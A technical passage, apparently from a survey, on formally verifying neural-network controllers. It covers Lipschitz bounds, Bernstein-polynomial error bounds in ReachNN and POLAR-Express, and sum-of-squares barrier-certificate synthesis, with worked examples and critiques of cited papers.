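Huang and colleagues tighten the rule by first computing an interval that contains each neuron's input. The slope of tanh at z is 1 − tanh²(z), which is well below 1 unless z is near zero. In the one-neuron example, when the domain is restricted to the part from 0.5 to 1, the input of tanh lies between 1 and 2, its slope is at most 0.42, and L falls from 4 to 1.68. A ReLU neuron whose input is always negative has a constant output and can be left out of the calculation. ReachNN computes these intervals layer by layer, from input to output, and multiplies the tightened constants.

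Even so, the product can be far too large. It is calculated as if each layer received the difference that it stretches most and the steepest slope applied to every neuron at once. For example, the network k(x) = tanh(x) − tanh(x) has two neurons and is zero everywhere. Its first weight matrix is a column with entries 1 and 1, and its second is a row with entries 1 and −1. Each has norm √2, so the product is 2, whereas the true constant is 0.

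The discrepancy grows with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives a 30-layer network for which the product is 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of the test region has norm 0.0015. The network may be steeper elsewhere, so the ratio may overstate how loose the product is, but a constant of 10¹⁰ is too large for any sampling scheme to use.

### Tighter estimates

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so practical methods look for better upper bounds. A widely used one, LipSDP, dates from 2019 and keeps track of how the neurons' changes combine. The two-neuron network above shows how it works. Let the input change by a, and let the outputs of the two neurons change by v₁ and v₂. Because tanh has a slope between 0 and 1, each vᵢ lies between 0 and a, so vᵢ(a − vᵢ) ≥ 0. Adding twice each of these nonnegative terms to the squared change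 of the output gives

(v₁ − v₂)² ≤ (v₁ − v₂)² + 2v₁(a − v₁) + 2v₂(a − v₂) = a² − (a − v₁ − v₂)² ≤ a².

The output therefore changes by no more than the input does, and L = 1 is a valid bound, half the product of norms. LipSDP cannot reach the true value of 0 because it does not use the fact that both neurons always receive the same input and so have the same slope.

For a larger network, a semidefinite program searches for the best factor for each neuron, in place of the 2s above. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) points out that the resulting condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the computed constant is generally above the true one. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) allows only one factor per neuron, because counterexamples show that a more general version using a full matrix of factors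 is not always correct.

Some published estimates of the Lipschitz constant are not upper bounds. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes CLEVER, which uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate from sampled slopes. CLEVER scales well and is often close to the true constant, but it provides no certificate, so it cannot supply a μ for a barrier proof. LipMIP computes the exact constant of a ReLU network on a bounded domain but requires much more computation.

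The computation LipSDP needs rises steeply with network depth. ECLipsE-Gen-Local splits the large semidefinite program into one small problem per layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. Like ReachNN, it computes an interval for each neuron's input, but it uses these intervals to set separate slope limits for each neuron, and it passes information about earlier layers forward in a matrix. When Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the radius of the input region from 5 to 1/3125 for the 30-layer network, the certified bound fell by many orders of magnitude, until it was close to the gradient norm at the centre. The gain was smaller on an image classifier with three hidden layers, which is closer in size to a typical controller. For this classifier, the local bounds certified inputs within a radius 6.14 times larger, on average, than the product of norms did.

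These gains come from small regions. Xu and Sivaranjani note that the local bound is close to the global one on a large region. For a barrier proof over all of Ψ, an engineer would have to divide Ψ into parts and compute a constant for each.

### The a priori bound

Given L, the tossed coins behind the Bernstein formula lead directly to an error bound. Let wⱼ be the length of the box in variable j. The value k̃(x) is the average of k(X), where X is a random grid point with mean x. Its j-th coordinate has variance wⱼ²tⱼ(1 − tⱼ)/dⱼ, which is at most wⱼ²/(4dⱼ). Since k(X) differs from k(x) by at most L‖X − x‖, and an average is never larger than the root of the average square,

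|k̃(x) − k(x)| ≤ L · average of ‖X − x‖ ≤ (L/2) · √(Σ wⱼ²/dⱼ).

Replacing every wⱼ by the longest side gives the slightly weaker form in ReachNN:

μ = (L/2) · √(Σ 1/dⱼ) · (longest side of the box).

This bound needs no samples beyond those that define k̃, and it holds for every network with Lipschitz constant L. For the one-neuron example at degree 3 it gives (4/2) · √(1/3) · 2 = 2.31, more than five times the true error of 0.43. The constant polynomial k̃ = 0 gives a smaller bound, μ = 1.93. At the zero level of 0.6 − x², the loop with the cubic moves inwards at a speed of only 0.84, so an engineer relying on the a priori bound would have to reject a valid certificate.

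The bound shrinks very slowly as the degree rises. In the example it is 4/√d, which falls to 0.45 at degree 79 and to 0.01 only at degree 160,000, whereas the true error reaches 0.01 at a degree of about 280. The bound is this loose because it covers every function with slope up to 4, including those with kinks, and does not use the smoothness of tanh.

Yang and colleagues state this bound for the unit cube, so L must be the Lipschitz constant of the network after its inputs are rescaled to that cube. They do not explain how they obtained the bound of 0.05 in their Van der Pol example. For a network with Lipschitz constant 4 on a square with sides of length 2, the polynomial would need degree 12,800 in each variable for the formula to give that value.

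### The sampled bound

ReachNN's second bound measures the error at many points and uses L only for the gaps between them. It divides the box into cells by cutting each side into pⱼ equal parts, and evaluates both functions at the centre c of every cell. For any other x in the cell,

|k̃(x) − k(x)| ≤ |k̃(x) − k̃(c)| + |k̃(c) − k(c)| + |k(c) − k(x)|.

The middle term is the measured error. With one variable, k̃ is no steeper than k, so each of the outer terms is at most L times half the width of the cell. Huang and colleagues apply the same reasoning in several variables, with half the cell's diagonal in place of half its width, and obtain

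μ = (largest error at a cell centre) + L · √(Σ (wⱼ/pⱼ)²).

In the one-neuron example, 400 cells have a width of 0.005 each. The allowance for the gaps is 4 · 0.005 = 0.02, so the bound is 0.43 + 0.02 = 0.45. Only 20 cells are needed to confirm the certificate 0.6 − x². The largest error at their centres is 0.42 and the allowance is 0.4, so the total is 0.82, just below the permitted 0.84.

The proof of the general formula mistakenly assumes that k̃ has the network's Lipschitz constant L in several variables too, which can be false. For example, the distance from the origin, √(x₁² + x₂²), has L = 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable on the unit square, x₁ + x₂ − 0.586x₁x₂, has slope √2 at the origin. k̃ does keep the network's limit on the slope in each variable separately, so its Lipschitz constant is at most √n · L in n variables. Multiplying the allowance by (1 +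 √n)/2 therefore repairs the proof. ReachNN's benchmarks have two to four variables, for which this factor ranges from 1.2 to 1.5, so the published conclusions probably still hold.

The number of cells is a more serious problem. To keep the allowance below δ, Huang and colleagues cut side j into L · wⱼ · √n/δ parts, rounded up. For L = 4 and sides of length 2, the totals, even without the correction, are:

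| State variables | Cells for an allowance of 0.1 | Cells for an allowance of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 400 |
| 2 | 13,000 | 320,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 million | 330 million |
| 4 | 660 million | 4.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 6 | 5.7 × 10¹³ | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ |
| 9 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 5.2 × 10²⁷ |

Within its range, however, the method works for any polynomial, not only the Bernstein polynomials used in ReachNN, because the triangle inequality still holds if the polynomial's own Lipschitz constant replaces L in the first term. The minimax cubic for the one-neuron network, −3.433x + 1.596x³, has slope at most 3.43 on [−1, 1]. With 400 cells the allowance is (4 + 3.43) · 0.0025 ≈ 0.02, and the proven bound is about 0.11. The same number of samples thus certifies a μ that is a quarter of the value for the Bernstein cubic.

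### ReachNN's experiments

ReachNN bounds the states that a system can reach instead of looking for barrier certificates. At each control step, it draws a small box around those states, fits a new Bernstein polynomial there, and passes the polynomial and its error bound to Flow*, a program that encloses the solutions of differential equations. The 2019 tests checked whether 24 controllers would bring six systems with two to four state variables into a goal region after a fixed number of steps. The controllers had three or four layers, with 20 or 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

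ReachNN proved that the goal is reached for 16 of the 24 controllers, with error bounds from 0.001 to 0.021. It was compared with Sherlock, which accepts only ReLU networks, and Verisig, which accepts only sigmoid and tanh networks. Sherlock proved all six ReLU controllers and was between 7 and 457 times faster than ReachNN, which in the worst case took 5,487 seconds against Sherlock's 12. On the four controllers that both ReachNN and Verisig verified, ReachNN took 244 to 1,481 seconds and Verisig 7 to 27. But ReachNN also verified two sigmoid controllers that Verisig could not, and four of the six controllers that mix activation functions, which neither of the other tools accepts.

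Most of the computing time went into bounding the error between samples. For several controllers, the final error bound is almost equal to the allowance the user set, such as 0.0009995 for a setting of 0.001. Huang and colleagues also sampled the actual errors on the initial box of the second benchmark. For the sigmoid and tanh networks, these were on the order of 10⁻⁴, while the reported bounds are about 0.02. The bounds may apply to wider boxes later in the run, so the comparison is rough, but a difference of about a hundredfold leaves a lot of room for a better error analysis.

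For the ReLU network the sampled error was about 10⁻¹², and Huang and colleagues concluded that Bernstein polynomials approximate ReLU networks more precisely. A simpler explanation is that the network had no kink inside this small box and was therefore linear there, since Bernstein polynomials reproduce linear functions exactly. Over a region as large as Ψ, ReLU's advantage is likely to disappear or reverse. Kern and colleagues prove that when polynomials replace a network's activation functions, the error is asymptotically smaller for smooth activation functions than for ReLU.

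### Retraining for a small Lipschitz constant

Both bounds are proportional to L or contain a term that is, so a controller with a smaller L is easier to verify. Huang and colleagues tested this on a pendulum balanced on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. The original ReLU controller had a Lipschitz bound of 874.5, and the error bounds grew so fast that the analysis became useless at the tenth of 25 steps. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on the product of its layer norms. The new controller had three layers of 50 neurons and a Lipschitz bound of 14.7. It stabilised the pendulum about as well as the original, and ReachNN enclosed its runs much more tightly.

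The smaller L greatly reduces the number of samples, because that number contains a factor of L for every variable. In this example, the initial box has sides of 0.05, and an allowance of 0.01 would require about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ cells for the original controller and 4.7 × 10⁸ for the new one, or 12.5 million times fewer.

In 2020 Huang and colleagues built the retraining into a new version of the tool, ReachNN*, and moved the sampling to a graphics processor. This made the analysis 7 to 422 times faster, although the two largest speedups came from runs that did not prove the goal. In one test the controller had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. Analysing the original network took 12,718 seconds and gave no answer, while analysing the retrained network succeeded in 103 seconds. Retraining took about four minutes on average.

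The proof again covers only the imitation network, and in the obstacle test the user allowed a regression error of 0.4 between it and the original network. This doesn't matter if the engineer can replace the original with the imitation, and SRLBC retrains its controllers anyway. But SRLBC's reward doesn't penalise L, so nothing in its training keeps the next μ small.

### Bounding neurons and cells instead of the whole network

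Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write in *POLAR-Express* that newer methods have replaced sampling whole networks, because such sampling cannot handle more than a few dimensions. POLAR-Express, which succeeds POLAR, applies the sampled bound to one neuron at a time. An activation function has a single input and a known Lipschitz constant, so the number of samples no longer grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For ReLU, the tool uses no samples because the largest error is known exactly. It then combines the polynomials and their error intervals layer by layer.

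The progress is clear from the benchmarks that all three tools share. Wang and colleagues used a slower processor than the earlier tests, and the times for POLAR-Express are for a single thread:

| Benchmark and controller | ReachNN (2019) | ReachNN* (2020) | POLAR-Express (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ReLU | proved, 3,184 s | proved, 26 s | proved, 0.2 s |
| 1, tanh | unknown, 543 s | unknown, 76 s | proved, 2.7 s |
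| 2, sigmoid | proved, 280 s | proved, 13 s | proved, 0.8 s |
| 6, ReLU | proved, 7,842 s | proved, 1,126 s | proved, 0.1 s |
| 6, sigmoid | "no", 32,499 s | "no", 77 s | proved, 0.8 s |

The last row also shows that a "no" from the older tools did not mean that the controller misses its goal, since Verisig, too, had proved that this one reaches it. POLAR-Express then verified a quadrotor model with 12 state variables in about nine minutes.

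A small error at each neuron does not guarantee a small error for the network. Wang and colleagues compared two cubics for the sigmoid, one with an error interval about 0.0003 wide and the other about 0.0005 wide. When they substituted the same uncertain input into both, the cubic with the narrower interval had an error of up to 0.048, and the other had an error of up to 0.025. POLAR-Express therefore tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and chooses between them after the substitution. Its output is a polynomial with a proven error interval, which is the form a barrier search needs. On a region as wide as Ψ, however, the intervals start wide and grow with every layer.

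Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, train a network to approximate a known function and prove that the two differ by at most a given amount everywhere in a domain. They then treat the difference as a bounded disturbance, as SRLBC does. The method can also be applied to the barrier problem, with k̃ as the known function and the trained controller as the approximating network.

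Their tool covers the domain with boxes. In each box it replaces the known function by a linear approximation, the tangent plane at the centre, plus an interval for the remainder. A network verifier then searches for a state where the network differs too much from this approximation. If there is none, the bound holds in that box. If the verifier finds one, the tool computes the true difference between the network and the function there. If that difference is too large, the proposed bound is wrong. Otherwise the approximation was too coarse, and the tool cuts the box in two. It chooses the cut by testing which variable contributes most to the approximation's error, so it makes small boxes only where the functions curve.

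Using the actual slopes requires far fewer cells than allowing for the steepest slope in every direction. In the one-neuron example, L allows the gap between k̃ and k to change at a rate of up to 8, but the gap never changes faster than 1.68 because the two functions mostly rise and fall together. Evaluating both slopes at the centre of each cell and bounding only the curvature proves an error bound of 0.44 with 20 cells, while the Lipschitz method needed 400 cells for 0.45. Vertovec and colleagues similarly bound a network's gradient on small regions, and such bounds could also supply a separate L for every cell.

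This kind of proof also helps a barrier search because k̃ can be any smooth function, such as a fitted polynomial of low total degree. Mathiesen and colleagues note that the error bound may differ from box to box, so the disturbance need not be as large everywhere as in the worst box. They test ReLU-type networks in up to seven dimensions, while SRLBC's benchmarks have up to 12 state variables. The number of boxes still grows quickly with the dimension if the functions curve in many variables at once.

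## Searching for a certificate with sum-of-squares optimisation

If f is a polynomial, then once SRLBC has replaced the network with k̃(x) + ε, each barrier condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative or positive on some set. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is NP-hard. The search for B therefore uses a stronger condition that a computer can check quickly.

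### Sums of squares and Gram matrices

A polynomial is a sum of squares if it equals p₁² + … + p_r² for some polynomials p₁ to p_r, and it is then never negative. To look for the squares, one writes the polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of monomials and Q is a symmetric matrix, the Gram matrix. For x⁴ − x² + 1 and z = (1, x, x²), matching coefficients leaves one number c free. The rows of Q are

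- (1, 0, −c)
- (0, 2c − 1, 0)
- (−c, 0, 1)

If Q has no negative eigenvalues, it factors as RᵀR, and the polynomial is the sum of the squares of the entries of Rz. This factorisation exists for every c from 1/2 to 1. At c = 1/2 it gives (x² − 1/2)² + 3/4, and at c = 1 it gives (1 − x²)² + x². At c = 0 the matrix represents the same polynomial, but it has −1 on its diagonal, so it has a negative eigenvalue and cannot be factored this way.

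Finding a matrix without negative eigenvalues whose entries satisfy given linear equations is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem for which efficient solvers exist. If the polynomial has unknown coefficients that enter linearly, a single SDP finds both the polynomial and its Gram matrix, so the solver can search for B and prove its properties in one step.

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. The classic example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. A search can therefore miss a valid B if the conditions on B have no proof in the sum-of-squares form that the search uses.

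### Restricting an inequality to a set

The barrier conditions apply only on certain sets. The certificate B = 0.6 − x², for instance, is nonnegative on Θ but not everywhere. Multipliers handle this. To prove p ≥ 0 on the set where h₁ ≥ 0, …, h_s ≥ 0, one looks for sums of squares σ₀, …, σ_s with

p = σ₀ + σ₁h₁ + … + σ_s h_s.

Every term on the right is nonnegative on the set, so p is too. For Θ, where 0.25 − x² ≥ 0, the constant multiplier 1 is enough to show that 0.6 − x² is nonnegative, since 0.6 − x² = 0.35 + 1 · (0.25 − x²). If all points in the set also satisfy an equation ℓ(x) = 0, the multiplier of ℓ can be any polynomial, because its product with ℓ is zero on the set.

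The h for the interval from l to u should be (x − l)(u − x), which is nonnegative exactly when x is in the interval. *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) prints (x − l)(x − u) instead, which is nonnegative outside the interval. A solver given that version would prove the inequality outside the interval instead of inside it.

Putinar's theorem of 1993 is a partial converse. It guarantees that the multipliers exist if p is strictly positive on the set and the h's satisfy a compactness condition, namely that N − ‖x‖² can itself be written in the form above for some number N. If the set lies in a known ball, adding the redundant inequality N − ‖x‖² ≥ 0 satisfies this condition, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Completeness of SDP-Based Barrier Certificate Synthesis over Unbounded Domains*.

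One of their examples shows why both requirements matter. The polynomial x is nonnegative on the half-line x³ ≥ 0, but it cannot be written as σ₀ + σ₁x³. Setting x = 0 would give σ₀(0) = 0, so every square in σ₀ would contain the factor x², and the right-hand side would have no term of degree one. The polynomial x + 0.01 has no such representation either, because the leading terms of σ₀ and σ₁x³ have even and odd degree respectively and so cannot cancel. If the bound x² ≤ N is added, Putinar's theorem guarantees a representation of x + 0.01, but there is still none for x.

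A neural controller needs a bounded Ψ because k̃ and μ are defined over a box. For other systems, Wu and colleagues add one variable to map unbounded sets onto a sphere. On one benchmark, this produced a certificate of degree 5, while the usual method had found none up to degree 6.

Putinar's theorem does not limit the degree of the multipliers. According to Yang and colleagues, the known bound is exponential in the number of variables and in the degrees of the polynomials, so SRLBC fixes a much lower degree in advance. A proof can fail because this degree is too low. *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Amorese and Lahijanian, 2025) gives the example of a degree-6 polynomial that is clearly nonnegative on [0, 1]. The proof of nonnegativity fails with a multiplier of degree 2 but succeeds with one of degree 6.

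### The three constraints

Let the inequalities gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 describe Θ, hⱼ(x) ≥ 0 describe Ψ and qₖ(x) ≥ 0 describe Xu. SRLBC looks for a polynomial B, a polynomial λ, sums of squares σᵢ, κₖ, φⱼ and ν, and small positive numbers δ₁ and δ₂ such that these three expressions are sums of squares:

- B(x) − Σ σᵢ(x)gᵢ(x)
- −B(x) − δ₂ − Σ κₖ(x)qₖ(x)
- L_f B(x, ε) − λ(x)B(x) − Σ φⱼ(x)hⱼ(x) − ν(x, ε)(μ² − ε²) − δ₁

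The first condition makes B nonnegative on Θ, and the second makes it negative on Xu. In the third, L_f B(x, ε) is ∇B(x) · f(x, k̃(x) + ε), and the solver treats ε as one more variable. The factor μ² − ε² is nonnegative exactly when |ε| ≤ μ, so its multiplier ν restricts the inequality to the allowed errors. The term λB vanishes where B = 0, and λ may take either sign because B = 0 is an equation.

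The variable ε can often be eliminated. If the input enters as f(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u, the Lie derivative is linear in ε, so its minimum is at ε = μ or ε = −μ. Two constraints in x alone can then replace the third constraint. A controller with m outputs needs 2^m such constraints, which take little computation for one or two outputs.

### Why the multiplier form needs no strict inequality

The barrier theorem requires L_f B > 0 where B = 0, because the non-strict version allowed the false certificate x³. The third constraint is sound even with δ₁ = 0. It then gives L_f B ≥ λB for every x in Ψ and every allowed ε. Along a run, write b(t) = B(x(t)) and ℓ(t) = λ(x(t)), and let E(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ ℓ(s) ds). By the product rule,

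(E · b)′ = E · (b′ − ℓb) ≥ 0.

So E(t)b(t) never falls below its starting value b(0), and

b(t) ≥ b(0) · exp(∫₀ᵗ ℓ(s) ds) ≥ 0.

A run that starts in Θ therefore never reaches a state where B is negative. The proof uses Grönwall's inequality, which applies because λ is a polynomial and so stays bounded along any run of finite length.

That requirement excludes the false certificate. For ẋ = 1 and B = −x³, in the sign convention used here, the inequality is −3x² ≥ −λ(x)x³, so λ(x) must be at least 3/x for every x > 0. No polynomial satisfies this, because 3/x is unbounded near zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie's sum-of-squares program also contains a λB term, so the error in their theorem does not affect the certificates they computed with the program.

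### A certificate by hand

For the one-neuron example with its Bernstein cubic, the closed loop is

ẋ = −1.320x + 0.392x³ + ε.

Let B = 0.6 − x². Θ is the set where 0.25 − x² ≥ 0, Ψ is the set where 1 − x² ≥ 0, and Xu is the set where both x² − 0.81 ≥ 0 and 1 − x² ≥ 0. With multiplier 1, the expression in the first constraint simplifies to 0.35. In the second constraint, multipliers of 1 for x² − 0.81 and 0 for 1 − x² give 0.21 − δ₂. Both expressions are sums of squares for any δ₂ up to 0.21.

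For the third constraint, the Lie derivative is

L_f B = 2.640x² − 0.784x⁴ − 2xε.

Choosing λ = −1 adds B and gives 0.6 + 1.640x² − 0.784x⁴ − 2xε. The negative fourth power would make this expression negative for large x. The domain multiplier φ = 0.784x² removes it, because subtracting 0.784x²(1 − x²) leaves 0.6 + 0.856x² − 2xε. The error multiplier ν = 2 then gives

0.6 − 2μ² + 0.856x² − 2xε + 2ε².

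For μ = 0.45 this equals

0.195 + 0.356x² + 2(ε − x/2)²,

which is a sum of squares. Sampling the network in 400 cells proved an error bound of 0.45, so the tanh controller is safe. The constant 0.195 easily covers the rounding of the coefficients to three decimals.

A larger μ is possible with the same φ. If λ = −s for a constant s, and ν is also constant, the expression is a sum of squares if (1.856 − s)ν ≥ 1 and νμ² ≤ 0.6s. Together these conditions give μ² ≤ 0.6s(1.856 − s). This bound is largest at s = 0.928, where it allows μ up to about 0.72. The true limit for this B is 0.84, the speed at which the loop moves inwards at the zero level. The difference comes from φ, which is needed only for large x but also subtracts 0.188 at the zero level, where x² = 0.6.

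A quadratic λ avoids the loss. With λ = −1.085 + 0.784x², the product λB cancels the fourth power by itself, so φ can be zero, and the proof works for every μ below 0.84. The quadratic λ therefore needs less sampling, since it can use the bound of 0.82 from 20 cells, while a constant λ needs about 30 cells.

With the a priori bound μ = 2.31 on ε, the search must fail for every choice of B. With ε = 0, the loop moves inwards at 0.902 at x = 0.9 and more slowly between 0.5 and 0.9. A constant ε of 0.91, which this bound allows, therefore carries a run from Θ into the unsafe set. The failed search is not evidence that the controller is unsafe.

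### Two unknowns multiplied together

In the hand calculation, B was known in advance. A solver has to find B and λ together, and the third constraint contains their product. With B = c − x² and λ = −s, for example, the constant term of −λB is cs, a product of two unknowns. An SDP allows only constraints linear in the unknowns, so these products turn the problem into a bilinear matrix inequality, which is NP-hard in general and can have solutions that are only locally optimal. SRLBC has a second product of this kind because it also enlarges the initial set during the search.

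The simplest remedy is to fix λ and solve one SDP for B and the remaining multipliers. Wu and colleagues use λ = −1 in their experiments. The choice can matter a great deal, as the largest μ for B = 0.6 − x² with the multipliers above shows:

| λ | Largest μ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.11 |
| −0.1 | 0.32 |
| −0.5 | 0.64 |
| −1 | 0.72 |
| −1.5 | 0.57 |
| −1.8 | 0.25 |

λ is a rate per unit of time, so no value suits every system. If an engineer measured time in units ten times as long, λ = −1 would have the effect of −0.1 in the table. Each value costs only one SDP, so trying a dozen of them over several orders of magnitude is a sensible first step.

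Prajna and Jadbabaie avoid the product of λ and B by fixing one factor at a time. They first set λ = 0 and search for B, then keep this B and search for λ, and then keep that λ and search for a new B. Each step is an SDP. This alternation raised the tolerated disturbance from 0.005 to 0.625 and then to 1.

The one-neuron example behaves in much the same way. With λ = 0 the certificate 0.6 − x² tolerates no disturbance, so the alternation must start from μ = 0. Fixing this B and searching for λ gives the quadratic λ above and allows any μ below 0.84. Fixing that λ and searching for B again gives B = 0.8 − x², which works for μ up to 0.897. No certificate of any kind exists beyond 0.902, so three steps come within 1% of the best possible result. The alternation may do less well on larger problems. The tolerated disturbance cannot shrink from one step to the next, because the previous solution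 remains valid, but the process can stop at a pair B and λ that neither step can improve alone.

Alternation is still used. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) apply it to robot models. They search for a control law along with B, which adds another product of unknowns. They also leave the sign of B's multiplier free, for the reason given above.

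SRLBC passes the whole bilinear problem to PENBMI, a solver that combines penalty and barrier methods with an augmented Lagrangian. Ren and Zhao tested PENBMI on 1,000 random polynomial systems with two to five state variables, using multipliers of degree 2 and a limit of one hour per system. It found a certificate for 36.4% of them. From two variables to five, the success rate fell from 54.8% to 27.2% and the average time rose from 1.3 to 55 seconds.

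These were all failures of the search, because Ren and Zhao built each system around a known certificate. They chose a random polynomial B and defined the dynamics so that L_f B is, up to sign, the squared length of ∇B. This is a sum of squares, so every test system has a certificate that meets the derivative condition with λ = 0. An ordinary SDP with λ = 0 could search for it, but Ren and Zhao did not include this simpler search in their comparison. The results are a reason for caution about relying on PENBMI alone, but they are weak evidence about sum-of-squares methods in general.

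Ren and Zhao's own remedy is to guess B. Once B is fixed, all the multipliers, including λ, enter linearly, and checking the guess takes three SDPs. They trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 systems constructed in the same way and let it propose a polynomial for each test system. The check confirmed 61.0% of the proposals, in 1.8 seconds per system on average. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. Because the training and test systems came from the same generator, the success rate may be lower for systems that arise in engineering. A closed loop containing a Bernstein polynomial looks quite different from the training systems.

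### How the problem grows

A polynomial B of degree d in n state variables has (n + d choose d) coefficients. With nine variables, B has 55 coefficients at degree 2 and 715 at degree 4. B had degree 2 in nine of SRLBC's twelve benchmark systems and degree 4 in the other three.

The derivative constraint is much larger than B. It has n + 1 variables, because ε counts as one. If its degree is 2m, the Gram matrix has (n + 1 + m choose m) rows, and matching coefficients gives (n + 1 + 2m choose 2m) equations. The table lists rows and then equations:

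| State variables | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10; 35 | 20; 84 | 35; 165 |
| 3 | 15; 70 | 35; 210 | 70; 495 |
| 6 | 36; 330 | 120; 1,716 | 330; 6,435 |
| 9 | 66; 1,001 | 286; 8,008 | 1,001; 43,758 |
| 12 | 105; 2,380 | 560; 27,132 | 2,380; 203,490 |

For a fixed degree, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of state variables, as Prajna and Jadbabaie stress, but the exponent rises with the degree. Going from 6 to 12 variables multiplies the number of equations by 7 at degree 4 and by 32 at degree 8. A standard interior-point solver stores a square matrix with one row per equation. At degree 8, it takes about 15 gigabytes for nine variables and about 330 gigabytes for twelve.

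The degree of this constraint grows with the degree of k̃, so an engineer has to balance a small μ against a small SDP. With nine states and a quadratic B, a k̃ of total degree 7 already gives a constraint of degree 8, which is close to the limit of what an ordinary computer can handle.

Chaubey and colleagues avoid approximation errors in their robot models by replacing cos θ and sin θ with new variables c and s, which satisfy c² + s² = 1 and have polynomial derivatives. On two models, this certified a larger region with less computation than the finest piecewise approximation they tried. In principle the same method applies to tanh neurons, since y = tanh(z) has the derivative (1 − y²)ż. But no polynomial equation links y to z, so the constraints would capture only part of the relation between them, and every neuron would add a variable. With nine states and 150 neurons, a Gram matrix for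 degree 4 would have 12,880 rows. For networks of that size, using a polynomial with an error bound takes far less computation.

### When a certificate must exist

A safe system may have no barrier certificate. If ẋ = 0, the state never changes, so the system is safe as long as Θ and Xu do not overlap. But in the one-neuron setting, any B that is nonnegative on Θ and negative on Xu must be zero somewhere between them. L_f B is also zero there, so the strict condition fails.

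This system is safe only if nothing disturbs it. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) proves that a certificate exists if the system is robustly safe, meaning that it stays safe under any disturbance to ẋ up to some positive size. The theorem also assumes that the closures of the initial and unsafe sets are disjoint and that the set of safe states is bounded.

The proof constructs the certificate from the set V of all states that the disturbed system can reach. A run of the undisturbed system crosses the boundary of V at most once. If it could return to the boundary, a small disturbance could push it out of V, which contradicts the definition of V. One can therefore define B(x) near the boundary as the time since the run through x crossed it, which is negative if the run has not crossed yet. This function increases at rate 1 along every run, and smoothing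 it gives a differentiable certificate.

Prajna and Rantzer (2005), in *On the Necessity of Barrier Certificates*, proved an earlier theorem for the simpler condition that L_f B has the right sign in the whole domain. They use duality to show that if no such B exists, there is a flow of mass from the initial set to the unsafe set, and hence an unsafe run. They assume that some function strictly decreases along every run in the domain. This excludes any domain with an equilibrium, including that of the one-neuron example, where the state can rest at 0. They suggest cutting out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which works if runs cannot both enter and leave it.

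For the approximated controller, the theorem has to allow for an unknown ε. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, uses a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving stability, to construct a barrier function for every robustly safe system. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, cover systems whose state may move in any of several directions at each point, as it may when ε is unknown. They also allow unbounded safe regions. The question is harder without robustness. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (2024) extends the known results for control barrier functions, a related kind of certificate, and describes a more general theorem as an open problem.

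If such a certificate exists, there is also one that an SDP can find. Ratschan's certificate satisfies its conditions with some margin, so on a bounded domain any polynomial close enough to it in value and gradient is also a certificate. For any polynomial certificate B, we can choose λ = −K · B with a constant K, so that the constraint contains L_f B + K · B². Near the zero level the first term is positive, and elsewhere the second outweighs it if K is large enough. The sum is therefore strictly positive for all x in Ψ and |ε| ≤ μ, and Putinar's theorem guarantees that the other multipliers exist, provided that they may depend on both x and ε.

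If the loop with k̃ is safe by some margin for every allowed ε, and its domain and sets meet the assumptions of these theorems, then a sum-of-squares certificate exists at some degree. Nobody knows that degree in advance, and a bilinear solver may fail to find the certificate even at the right degree. Yang and colleagues so claim that SRLBC is sound but not complete, and suggest raising the degree of the multipliers when it fails. Higher degrees do not help if μ is too large, as with the bound of 2.31.

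### Linear programs instead of semidefinite ones

By the enclosure property, a polynomial is nonnegative on the box if all its Bernstein coefficients are nonnegative, so this condition can replace the sum-of-squares condition. The Bernstein coefficients depend linearly on the coefficients of B, so for a fixed λ the search becomes a linear program, a simpler type of problem than an SDP.

In the one-neuron example with λ = −1 and ε = 0.45, the polynomial to check is

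0.6 − 0.9x + 1.640x² − 0.784x⁴.

The polynomial's smallest Bernstein coefficient on [−1, 1] is −0.73, so the test fails even though the polynomial is positive there. Cutting the interval at 0 raises the smallest coefficient to 0.375 on the right half and 0.6 on the left, and the proof succeeds. The case ε = −0.45 follows by symmetry. With two halves, this method works up to μ = 0.728, slightly higher than the hand-made multipliers reach with the same λ.

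Amorese and Lahijanian compared the Bernstein and sum-of-squares methods on discrete-time systems with random noise. For these systems, the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the system stays safe for a given number of steps. In theory the Bernstein method looks better, because the error of its bounds shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the Bernstein degree m rises, whereas the guaranteed rate for sums of squares is only logarithmic in the degree of the multipliers.

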